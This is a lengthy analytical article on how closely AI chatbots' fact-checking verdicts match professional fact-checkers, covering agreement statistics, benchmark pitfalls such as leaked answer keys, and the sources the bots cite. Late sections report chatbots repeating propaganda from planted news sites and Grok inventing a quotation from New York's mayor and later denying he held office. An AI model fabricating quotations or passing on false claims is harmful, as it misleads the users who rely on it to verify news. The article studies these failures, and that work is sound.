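| Study | Who rated what | Pairs giving the same verdict | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | Two organisations, 77 published claims | 64% | 0.47 |
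| Lee and colleagues | Two organisations, 749 published claims | 70% (89% after adjustments) | – |
| Allen and colleagues | Three hired fact-checkers, 207 articles | 63% | 0.38 |
| Aslett and colleagues | Usually five hired fact-checkers, new articles | – | 0.42 |
| Renault and colleagues, early version | Fact-checkers, 100 posts on X | 64.0% | – |
| Renault and colleagues, later version | Three hired fact-checkers, 188 posts on X | 59.3% | – |
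| Wilde and colleagues | Experts, about 300 claims from chatbot answers | about 80% | 0.39 |

Wilde and colleagues' experts have nearly the lowest agreement score corrected for chance, but one of the highest raw scores. About 20% of the claims in their test set were unsupported. If the experts marked claims false at about that rate, they would have matched by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and their alpha of 0.39 would correspond to raw agreement of about 80%. The same effect makes fact-checkers' archives look more consistent than they are, because a large majority of their verdicts are false. Two checkers who each call 90% of claims false would match 82% of the time by chance, and if they actually matched on 90%, their kappa would be only 0.44. Neither raw percentages nor kappas therefore compare well across sets with different base rates.

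Agreement rates depend heavily on how researchers treat near misses. Lee and colleagues' figure rises from 70% to almost 100% as more kinds of difference stop counting as disagreement. Amazeen, whom Poynter also interviewed, found high consistency among fact-checks of campaign advertisements when she treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same. She explained that the scales of PolitiFact and the Post matched too poorly for a finer comparison. Her approach suits a reader who only wants to know whether something is wrong with a claim, but it treats a small exaggeration the same as a fabrication.

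Lim found that the two organisations agreed fairly often on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements in between. Published comparisons may contain more of the clear-cut claims, since two newsrooms will both take up a rumour only if it is prominent and checkable.

Raters agree more when they start from the same evidence. In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020), two annotators judged claims from PolitiFact by reading PolitiFact's articles about them, and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.637. They weren't professionals, but they agreed more than the professionals in any of the studies above. The comparison is loose because PolitiFact's articles already contain the reasoning as well as the research. Still, it suggests that a good part of the disagreement among professionals arises while they find and weigh evidence, before they choose a label.

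### Parity and the ceiling

The idea of a human ceiling can be tested with a little algebra. Suppose that every claim is either true or false, that each professional gives the right verdict with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two professionals then match when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 64% gives p ≈ 0.76, since 0.76² + 0.24² is about 0.64. Agreement of 59.3% gives p ≈ 0.72. (The equation has a second solution, 0.24 in the first case, which would mean that professionals are usually wrong.)

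A checker who was always right would match a professional 76% of the time in the first case and 72% in the second, because that is how often the professional is right. Both figures are about 12 points higher than the professionals' agreement with each other. If a chatbot is right with probability q and a professional with probability p, they match with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). In the first case, a chatbot that matched professionals 64% of the time would therefore be as accurate as they are, and one that matched them 70% of the time would be right on about 88% of the claims.

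The result depends on the assumptions, of which the number of labels matters least. Renault and colleagues' fact-checkers had three categories (false, uncertain and true). If mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong labels, p, the chance that a fact-checker picks the right label, rises slightly, to 0.79 for 64% agreement and 0.75 for 59.3%.

Uneven difficulty matters more. If 28% of the claims were so easy that every professional got them right, and each professional guessed at random between two verdicts on the rest, they would agree with each other 64% of the time, but a perfect checker would also match them only 64% of the time. Real claims lie between this extreme and the uniform case, so with 64% agreement and independent errors, the best possible score is between 64% and 76%. The low agreement on half-true statements shows that difficulty varies, so the upper figure is probably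 too high.

Shared errors can make a perfect checker match professionals less often than they match each other. Professionals may rely on the same mistaken official statement, or on each other's articles. Suppose they all make the same mistake on 10% of claims, and their other errors are independent. If they agree 64% of the time overall, a perfect checker would match them only 65% of the time. If they share mistakes on 15% of claims, it would match them 59% of the time and seem less accurate than they are. A chatbot that repeated their mistakes would score higher. Matching professionals more often than they match each other is good evidence of a chatbot's accuracy only if it reached its verdicts without access to their work.

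The derivation also assumes that each claim has one correct label. When two experts differ on how much evidence "most states" requires, neither has made a mistake, and p measures how often a professional applies the usual threshold. A chatbot can match professionals on such claims by learning that threshold, without knowing any more facts.

### Scoring against a panel's verdict

Many tests use the majority verdict of several professionals, which is more reliable than one person's. Under the same simple assumptions, with each professional right 76% of the time, the majority of three would be right 86% of the time, and the majority of five 91%. A perfect chatbot would score 86% against the majority verdict of a panel of three but 76% against the panel's individual members. A score against a majority isn't comparable with a pairwise figure such as 64%.

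Comparing the chatbot with the panel's members is also unfair if their votes helped to form the majority. Each of the three professionals would match the panel's verdict 82% of the time, partly because each had voted on it. An equally accurate chatbot with no vote would match it only 69% of the time. A fair test leaves one professional out, forms the verdict from the others' votes, and scores both the chatbot and that professional against it.

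A milder version of the problem affects the best-known result in Allen and colleagues' paper. They asked ordinary Americans to rate the same 207 articles from just the headline and opening sentence. The average rating of a politically balanced group of 22, who also saw the publisher's name, had a correlation of 0.66 with the average of the three fact-checkers. This is higher than the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers, but it doesn't break the human ceiling, because an average of three ratings is steadier than a single one and easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker had agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with one another, the correlation with their average would have been about 0.72. By this standard the crowd came close to a professional without quite equalling one, which is still remarkable for people who spent about half a minute on each article.

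The majority verdict on an article can also depend on a single fact-checker. Aslett and colleagues found that asking people to search online made them more likely to believe false articles. They repeated the analysis using only articles whose most common verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind. On their main measure, the effect kept its direction but lost statistical significance in two of four studies. People who test chatbots could run the same check and report separate scores for claims on which a panel was nearly unanimous and claims on which it was split.

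Another method is to have a senior expert settle the disputes. Wilde and colleagues did this, then used the settled labels to test an AI judge that marks claims true or false. Senior fact-checkers later reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these, the judge was right or the claim was open to real doubt. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts had marked this true, so a chatbot that objected would have been scored as wrong.

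## How often chatbots agree with fact-checkers and with one another

In 2025, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other, according to *Fact-checking using AI*, the latest version (September 2026) of a paper by Renault and colleagues. It covers 188 posts that both Grok and Perplexity had answered on X. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3, which xAI has since replaced, gave the same verdict as a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the three fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

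The early version was less favourable to the bots. On 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers in 54.5% of cases and Perplexity in 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other in 64.0%. This older result still circulates, and Bobek and colleagues cite it as "about 54%".

### How much the two versions show

| | Early version, 100 posts | Later version, 188 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |
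| Grok with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Perplexity with fact-checkers | 57.7% | – |
| Grok's shortfall | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Estimated accuracy of a fact-checker | 79% | 75% |
| Estimated accuracy of Grok | 65% | 73% |

Grok's shortfall shrank by 8.1 points between the versions, but Grok's own score rose by only 3.4 points. The other 4.7 points came from the fact-checkers, who agreed with each other less on the larger set of posts. The smaller shortfall is therefore weak evidence that Grok improved.

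A gap of 1.4 points on 188 posts is fewer than three posts. The usual margin of error for a percentage, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is about seven points either way for 57.9% of 188 posts. Each post was rated three times, which narrows the margin somewhat, but it would still be four points if all 564 ratings were independent. Some of the error cancels out in the gap because Grok and the fact-checkers rated the same posts. Even so, the result is compatible with Grok being slightly better than a professional fact-checker or clearly worse.

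Renault and colleagues described both gaps in the early version as statistically significant. On 100 posts, the margin of error for a single percentage is nearly ten points, so a simple comparison would barely support that description for Grok's gap and would not support it for Perplexity's gap of 6.3 points. Their test presumably used several ratings per post. If it treated those ratings as independent, it overstated how certain the gaps were.

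The bottom two rows of the table apply the reasoning from the previous section to the three labels in these tests (false, uncertain and true). If a fact-checker is right with probability p, a bot is right with probability q, and wrong verdicts fall evenly on the two wrong labels, the two match with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)/2

In the later version, agreement of 59.3% among fact-checkers gives p ≈ 0.75, and Grok's 57.9% then gives q ≈ 0.73. So a bot that agrees with fact-checkers only 58% of the time can be right nearly three times in four. This estimate is rough because it assumes that mistakes are independent and that all posts are equally hard. Each point of agreement corresponds to about 1.6 points of accuracy, so the seven-point margin around Grok's score becomes a range of roughly 61% to 84% for its accuracy.

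Mantzarlis reads the research as showing that Grok "may be more right than wrong at scale" and may be improving, but he strongly advises against trusting it for a single check on fast-moving news or images of conflict. Both views can hold because a bot that is right on 73% of posts is wrong on more than one in four, and the person asking doesn't know whether it is right about theirs.

### Better scores through the API

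The API versions of Grok matched the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their scores did not differ significantly from the agreement among the fact-checkers. With only 100 posts, this comparison rules out a large shortfall but not a moderate one.

Part of the API versions' advantage may come from timing. The bot on X answered while people were still arguing about the post, whereas the researchers could run the API versions only after collecting the posts. By then the web held more evidence, possibly including published fact-checks. The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted by the news site Hvylya, wrote that Grok's evaluations roughly match those of professionals when the model can search. He was probably describing this experiment, in which case the better-scoring versions had access to that later evidence. Hindsight can't fully explain such gaps, however, because Wang and colleagues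 found higher API scores even with search off.

### Posts with a Community Note

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with X's volunteer checkers. Grok and Perplexity largely agreed with displayed Community Notes but called 21% to 28% of the posts that the notes flagged as misleading true, reports Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

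Wack and Warren's data from early 2026 give a slightly lower rate for Grok. Among the posts that users had asked about, 968 displayed a note, and Grok judged 152 of these (15.7%) true. But it gave a clear true or false verdict on only about 800 of the 968, so about 19% of its clear verdicts conflicted with a note. The two samples differ too much to show whether Grok improved.

Some of these conflicts are not disputes about facts. Wack and Warren had Claude sort the 171 notes on the 152 posts by what they objected to. Claude found that 57.3% of the notes called the post's central claim false. Another 37.4% didn't dispute the central claim but objected to its framing, added context, corrected a detail or pointed out that events had moved on. One of these acknowledged that "the core story is true". No human checked the sorting, but if it is correct, Grok and a note flatly contradicted each other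 on roughly 11% of the posts where both took a side.

Displayed notes only mark posts as misleading, so comparing a bot's verdicts with them can only show whether it is too trusting. The notes that X never displays offer a rough check on whether it is too skeptical. On posts that Grok judged true, volunteers marked the post as not misleading in 38% of their notes, compared with 20% on posts it judged false. The difference is in the same direction as Grok's verdicts, although each note is only one person's opinion.

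Posts with displayed notes are also unusual, making up just 3.3% of Wack and Warren's final sample. Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts users ask Grok about and those that draw notes, and most of that overlap was among highly visible posts. Agreement with notes is therefore weak evidence of how well Grok checks the obscure posts that users mostly ask it about.

### Grok against Perplexity

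Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts they both rated in 2025. They gave opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, on 13.6%. On the remaining third, one bot rated the post true or false and the other gave an intermediate verdict.

Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity matched 52.6% of the time, about what their separate scores against the fact-checkers would predict. The early version's figures imply that Grok was right on about 65% of posts and Perplexity on about 69%. If they made their mistakes independently, they would match 50% of the time. The closeness may be partly luck, since one figure comes from 100 posts and the other from a far larger set.

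Agreement looks much higher in Wack and Warren's 2026 comparison, where Perplexity's search-based model confirmed about 84% of Grok's true verdicts and 80% of its false ones, but those rates leave out the fifth of answered posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict. Perplexity called only three of 200 such posts mixed. It found the central claim accurate in 100 and inaccurate in 67, and couldn't settle the rest. Much of this difference comes from Perplexity's instructions, which were to decide whether the central claim held and to disregard loose wording or missing context.

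Including the mixed verdicts in their actual proportion lowers exact agreement to between 61% and 65%, depending on how one treats the posts that Perplexity couldn't settle. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13% to 14% of posts, or about one in seven, almost the same share as in 2025. The 2026 comparison used different posts and an API model instead of Perplexity's bot on X, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

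Based on the 2025 accuracy estimates, a verdict that Grok and Perplexity shared would be right about 89% of the time if the bots made mistakes independently, far more often than either bot alone. Their agreement is much less reassuring if they tend to make the same mistakes.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave several open models the same fixed evidence for each claim and found that Alibaba's Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and Google's Gemma model made mistakes on largely the same claims. Their error consistency, a kappa calculated on whether each answer was right or wrong, was 0.78. Both were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. In this experiment, switching to a smaller model from the same family changed the mistakes more than switching to a model from another family. Chatbots that search for themselves may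 read different pages and so make more varied mistakes, but two of them can also find the same misleading article.

### Five models on 997 claims

The broadest recent comparison of models is *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from Lenz. The company sells fact-checking, so it has an interest in the conclusion that relying on a single chatbot is risky. But it has published its code and the models' verdicts, which lets others check its counts.

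Lenz took the 1,000 most recent eligible claims that users had submitted to its platform, none of them older than 1 May 2026, and its software reworded each one in neutral language. In July 2026, five models with web search all judged the reworded claims: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5. Each had to write a short justification and then choose one of five labels (true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false), and could not decline to answer. Claude Fable 5 returned no valid answer on 145 claims, so Lenz put those to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded its verdicts as Fable's. Three claims still had no usable answer, which left 997.

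All five models chose the same label for 365 claims, or 37%. One model disagreed with the other four on another 25%, and two disagreed with the majority on 27%. On the remaining 11%, no label had a majority. On 40% of all claims, the models' verdicts differed by only one step, such as true and mostly true. On 23% they differed by two steps or more, and on 34 claims (3%) at least one model answered true and another false.

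Some pairs of chatbots also agreed more often than others. Gemini and Grok gave the same label 76% of the time, but Gemini and Sonar did so only 49% of the time. Grok and Sonar, which come from the same companies as the two bots on X, agreed 53% of the time. The average across all ten pairs was 63.4%.

Some of the widest splits concerned basic facts about the world. Gemini rated the claim that slavery is illegal in every country as true, Claude and Grok rated it mostly true, and GPT and Sonar rated it false. Claude and Gemini accepted a claim that the US Senate had approved a resolution halting hostilities against Iran, while the other three rejected it. Other claims were very unlike those that spread on social media. One was about whether a transformer oil exceeded a certain electrical loss at 70°C, and another was about whether the makers of the animated series *The Boondocks* had a European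 video standard in mind for the first season and an American one for later seasons.

The study had no correct answers for these claims, so it can't measure any model's accuracy, but it can give a minimum number of mistakes. If each claim has exactly one right label, at least 1,130 of the 4,985 verdicts (23%) were wrong, because that many would be wrong even if the most common label for every claim were right. Lenz acknowledges, however, that some claims could reasonably fit more than one label. The difference between "mostly true" and "true" would also hardly mislead anyone. The count also misses any mistakes on the 365 unanimous claims, which all five models could have got wrong.

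The design has several smaller weaknesses. Lenz ran each claim only once per model, so some of the disagreement is variation that might also appear if the same model answered twice. It also reworded the claims neutrally, which makes the task easier than interpreting a real post. Lenz tried to keep its own website out of the models' searches, but the site still appeared among the sources in 39 of 5,000 runs. In ten of those, the model cited Lenz's verdict on the claim it was judging, too few to change the overall results.

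### Why the models' figures don't line up with the professionals'

The average agreement between pairs of models in Lenz's study was 63.4%, almost the same as the 63.3% between pairs of fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues. On average, any three of the five models agreed unanimously on 49.2% of claims, and the three fact-checkers did so on 49.3% of articles. But the two studies differ in almost everything that affects these figures, so the similarity doesn't show that the models are as consistent as professionals.

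The fact-checkers and Lenz's models rated different material. The fact-checkers judged news articles from a set weighted towards content that Facebook's models had flagged as likely to be false. Lenz's users sent in claims of all kinds, and the models rated nearly half of them plainly true. Raters of any kind agree more often when most claims have an easy answer. Lenz's models also had five labels to choose from, two of which differed only slightly from their neighbours, while the fact-checkers had four, including "not sure".

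The number of raters also affects how often they all agree. Five raters are less likely to be unanimous than three, so Lenz's 37% can't be compared with the fact-checkers' 49.3%, even though the underlying rate of agreement is the same.

Chance-corrected scores can also mislead when they treat partial disagreement differently. Lenz's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 for five models is not directly comparable with the fact-checkers' Fleiss's kappa of 0.38. Lenz's alpha treats the labels as steps on a scale, so "true" against "mostly true" counts as a small disagreement, while the fact-checkers' kappa counts every mismatch as a complete one. By the stricter measure, the models score about 0.47, because their observed agreement was 63.4% and the mix of labels they used would produce 31.2% by chance: (0.634 − 0.312)/(1 − 0.312) ≈ 0.47. Lenz's comparison with a kappa of 0.619 for human annotators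 on AVeriTeC has the same problem.

Accuracy figures from separate tests are also hard to compare. Bobek and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which a language model reached about 69% accuracy, well above Grok's 57.9% agreement in 2025. This difference doesn't show that chatbots got worse, because the tests used different claims and counted matches differently. The choice of claims can also produce a favourable result. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions it had developed with NewsGuard. Every question came from a false narrative that China, Iran or Russia had promoted, so the test had the same limitation as NewsGuard's monitor.

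### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, chatbots and professional fact-checkers would judge the same posts, using the same labels and instructions and evidence from the same date. The posts would be a random sample of what users ask about. Testers would set aside one fact-checker from the panel, then measure how often that person and each chatbot agreed with the remaining members. They would also report results for true and false posts separately.

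A margin of error of three points either way would require a sample of about 1,000 posts, far more than 188. If three fact-checkers spent up to half an hour on each post, as Allen and colleagues allowed, the work would take up to 1,500 hours, which probably explains why researchers keep using smaller samples.

Testers would also have to ask each bot more than once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the staff found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Models from one company can differ as well. After Full Fact debunked AI-generated images of Earth, one Gemini model gave the correct answer and two others continued to get it wrong. A single score for "Gemini" would hide this difference, so testers have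 to name the exact version.

Wilde and colleagues come closest to this design. Their AI judge marked the same claims as the human experts, and they published the experts' low agreement (an alpha of 0.39) next to the judge's score. The judge achieved a macro F1 of 0.69 against labels settled by senior experts. For each label, F1 combines how often the judge was right when it used the label with the share of claims deserving that label that it found. The macro version gives "true" and "false" equal weight. Because F1 and alpha are on different scales, comparing the two numbers can't show whether the judge was better than a typical expert. That would require scoring each expert's original verdicts in the same way, against labels settled by people who had not seen that expert's verdicts.

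## What evidence the chatbot draws on

A chatbot can base a verdict on what it retained from its training text, on its own web search, or on evidence someone supplies with the claim. Chatbots that rely on memory do badly, search usually helps a lot, and an existing fact-check helps most. Chatbots are therefore weakest on claims nobody has checked yet, although the best models of early 2026 handled many of those too.

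### Memory, search and supplied summaries

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared all three sources. The study tested 15 models released in 2024 and early 2025 by OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact had checked since 2007. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose one of PolitiFact's six labels or "not enough information". The scores below cover the 6,137 claims for which every model returned a usable answer.

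To supply evidence, DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 condense 24,451 PolitiFact articles into one-paragraph summaries. For each claim, a search program picked the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning and added them to the model's instructions. For 98% of claims, the top six included the summary of PolitiFact's article on that claim.

They scored the models by macro F1, the measure that Wilde and colleagues used for their AI judge, averaged here over six labels. The score for each label combines precision and recall:

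F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When GPT-4o had both search and summaries, it almost never used "pants on fire" wrongly (precision 1.00), but it gave that label to only 64% of the claims that deserved it (recall 0.64). Its F1 for the label was therefore 0.78. Its macro F1, the average across all labels, was 0.92, compared with about 0.16 for picking labels at random.

| Macro F1 | Memory only | Web search | Six summaries | Search and summaries |
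|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

The nine standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32 from memory, so the weakest did no better than guessing. Their training text probably included many of PolitiFact's articles, but they could not reproduce the ratings. The six-point scale partly explains the low scores. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when choosing between true and false, but between 10% and 47% of the time on individual labels of the full scale.

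Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did little better. Three of the four improved, by an average of 0.06, and Google's scored 0.03 lower.

Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score but lowered Gemini's. Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a link in only 14 of its answers, which suggests it rarely found anything useful. OpenAI's search models found useful pages, and GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Much of the benefit of search therefore probably came from finding the fact-check that the test used as its answer key.

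The summaries raised scores by 233% on average, and the best standard models reached 0.90.

### The summaries contained the verdict

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to find the summary that matched the claim and copy the label. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning over it. Their experiment can't establish that, because no condition supplied the evidence without the verdict. It does show that most models can find and apply an existing fact-check, but it provides little evidence about how they handle claims nobody has checked.

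The models' agreement with PolitiFact is itself a sign of copying. GPT-4o chose PolitiFact's exact label for 86% of claims with the summaries and 77% with search alone. Snopes and PolitiFact, whose journalists mostly work separately, gave the same rating to about 70% of the claims both had rated. A model that reached its own verdicts on a six-point scale would be unlikely to exceed that figure by so much.

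Testers who want to measure how well a chatbot checks claims first have to remove pages that already give the answer. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) excluded pages from more than 150 fact-checking sites and limited its search to pages published before the claim.

Models score lower when they get the evidence without the verdict. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, each model read the answers that human annotators had collected about a claim, mixed with passages about other claims. The best single model, a small version of Qwen, was right on 186 of 300 claims (62%). Even without the 90 deliberately hard claims, which had conflicting or insufficient evidence, it got only 146 of 210 (70%) right.

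A Qwen model three times the size was right on only 156 claims, mainly because it more often declined to give a verdict. One claim named two men and said they were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the larger one answered that there was not enough evidence. Both answers are defensible, so even with the right page, a verdict depends on how much proof the reader requires. These were small open models with reasoning switched off, and a leading chatbot would probably score higher.

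When the researchers repeated the test without the relevant evidence, the smaller model still gave a verdict on 14% of claims and the larger one on 7%. Most of these verdicts were correct, presumably because the models drew on their training or on hints in the other passages. But in one case, copies of the smaller model cross-examined each other and rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, based on a passage about a prank website called React 365.

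Results from other experiments conflict on whether finding evidence or reading it causes more errors. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when hand-picked evidence replaced documents retrieved by a program. The program used basic word matching, which misses pages phrased differently from the claim. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), retrieval found the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, and 56 of the 62 remaining errors occurred even though that evidence had been found. The researchers had prepared the document collection themselves, which made searching much easier than on the open web. The results are compatible if the errors that remain after search improves are mainly errors of reading, which DeVerna and colleagues' design could not detect.

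### Newer models and claims without a fact-check

Newer models still check claims much better with web search. For *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) turned helpful Community Notes from 2025 into short claims in five languages and tested models on 3,578 of them, using only two labels. Grok 4.3 had a macro F1 of 0.54 from memory, 0.72 with reasoning and 0.84 with web search. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.68 from memory, slightly less with reasoning, and 0.78 with search. The labels matched the researchers' fact-checks only 90.3% of the time, so a perfect score would not have meant perfect accuracy.

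Singh and colleagues then gave the models the links that the Community Notes had cited, without the notes' conclusions. Grok's score rose by about 0.02 and GPT-5-nano's by 0.015, while Gemini's fell slightly. In the earlier experiment, PolitiFact's summaries had added 0.16 to GPT-4o's score on top of its own search. The tests differ in other ways, including the number of labels, but one would expect this contrast if much of the earlier gain came from PolitiFact's verdicts.

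The models in that test could also have found coverage published after the claims. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test with 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, many with images or videos. The models' training text ended before that quarter, and their search excluded pages newer than each claim. The table gives the share of claims that each model correctly accepted, rejected or left undecided.

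| | Memory only | Search limited to earlier pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% |

This is the best evidence that strong models can check a claim before anyone has published a fact-check of it. Many viral claims reuse an old video or misstate a published figure, and a search limited to earlier pages can expose both. However, this limit doesn't exclude older fact-checks of the same rumour, and it depends on web pages having the right dates.

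The test claims are also partly artificial. Fact-checkers rarely confirm claims, so Rothermel and colleagues had language models rewrite false claims as true ones until the two kinds were equally common. The rewritten claims might be easier to recognise than real ones, although the researchers found no noticeable advantage. Gemini scored a surprisingly high 81% from memory on claims newer than its training text, perhaps because it is good at judging what is plausible.

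The models were too skeptical when they relied on memory alone. Rothermel and colleagues scored verdicts from −1 to 1 and measured the average squared error, so a completely wrong verdict has a squared error of 4. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.05 on false claims and 1.21 on true ones. A model like that would often wrongly reject posts that people ask about on X, since about half of those posts seem to be true.

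The models' memory also goes out of date quickly. Among claims going back to 2020, every model without search had higher error on those made after its training text ended, with the average rising from about 0.6 to more than 0.8. Tests that use old claims therefore overstate how well models can check new ones from memory.

### What the bots cite

Fewer than a third of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample named or linked a source. That count includes answers that mentioned a specific outlet, document or institution without linking to it. Claude classified the answers, and human coders checked its labels for the verdicts but not for the sources.

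A chatbot may have run a search even when its answer cites no source. In Singh and colleagues' test, Grok 4.3 returned an average of 21.9 links per claim through the API. If the Grok bot on X searches as widely, its short replies leave out most of what it finds.

Grok cites X more than any other source. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that users shared, Grok cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia 12,507 times, more than any news outlet. Perplexity's sources were more balanced, with Wikipedia first, followed by Reddit and the US National Institutes of Health. These conversations cover all kinds of requests, so Grok may cite different sources when it checks facts. Still, relying on X to check a post on X is risky, because a rumour that many accounts repeat can look confirmed.

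Singh and colleagues also compared the websites that models cited with those cited in helpful Community Notes. The overlap was 0.62 for Grok, 0.13 for GPT-5-nano and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose links often led to Google search pages, YouTube or Reddit. When Grok received the notes' links, it cited fewer pages (13.9 per claim) and became slightly more accurate, so citing more sources does not guarantee a better verdict.

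OpenAI's search models cited fact-checking sites most often in DeVerna and colleagues' test, followed by news outlets and government sites. Nearly 99% of the cited sources had a good credibility rating from NewsGuard, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center, but the sources leaned left overall, even with PolitiFact excluded. A site's leaning was based on which party's supporters shared links to it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, not on what the site publishes. DeVerna and colleagues couldn't tell whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or the mix of reliable sources on the web.

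Search can also lead a chatbot to planted material. NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek cited an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, part of a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

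NewsGuard's earlier audits suggest that web access brought both benefits and harm. The chatbots it tested repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero as the chatbots gained live web access, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If all the other answers were debunks, these rose from 51% to 65%, so the drop in refusals was split almost evenly between more false claims and more debunks.

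Chatbots did well on the foreign propaganda in NPR's test, but Chinese chatbots did much worse on their own government's propaganda in a NewsGuard audit reported in August 2026. Seven of them failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). NPR's good results are weak evidence of how chatbots handle new claims, because the testers had to know that each narrative was false before they could use it. Someone had usually investigated it already, and a chatbot with search could find the result.

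### Before and after a fact-check appears

Full Fact's trial gives direct evidence of whether a published fact-check changes chatbots' answers. Its reporters recorded 33 errors before publication and six when they asked again afterwards. Five of the six had also appeared before publication, and one was new.

As with the Ryanair picture, all the models that had been wrong about a miscaptioned Green Party video corrected their answers. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected their answers about a fake image of burning Jewish charity ambulances and a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins, citing Full Fact's articles.

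The five remaining errors all concerned images or videos. In one, both Gemini models were wrong about the fake images of Earth. Grok still accepted a fake image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant and an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest. Gemini 3.1 Pro still called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated and misdated a video of a march in London. A fact-check is probably harder to match to a picture than to a statement, especially when the model has only a link to the post.

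Grok made the new error. It had first invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After publication it dropped the quotation but denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact didn't ask again about similar claims that had no new article, so other news coverage or ordinary variation between answers may explain some of the improvement. The citations are stronger evidence that Full Fact's articles improved the answers.

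Grok's public replies about the war in Iran show the same dependence. ASL19 counted how often they mentioned its own fact-checking service, Factnameh, which publishes in Persian. Mentions rose from three on 27 February 2026 to 147 the next day, when the war began, and 214 the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and reports in that period, or about one for every six mentions.

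Many of those replies concerned the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Some posts claimed that footage of the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh began checking the material within hours and traced key footage to the school. Grok repeatedly cited its findings. A fast fact-checker can therefore shorten the period when a chatbot has nothing reliable to find. But the count doesn't show how often Grok was right, or how many of its replies about the war cited no fact-checker. ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material.

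Some fact-checkers block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they did this, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. A chatbot may therefore be unable to read a fact-check that answers the user's question exactly.

Most of the posts that people ask about seem to get no check. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4% had no Community Note, displayed or not, at least seven months after users asked about them. Some of these posts may repeat claims that professional fact-checkers have checked elsewhere, but fact-checkers publish far too little to cover them all. For the rest, a chatbot has to work from news reports, official records and other people's posts. These may be enough to check a misquoted statistic or a recycled video, as Rothermel and colleagues' results suggest,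 but much less evidence is available for a picture of an event that happened an hour ago.

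## The errors chatbots make

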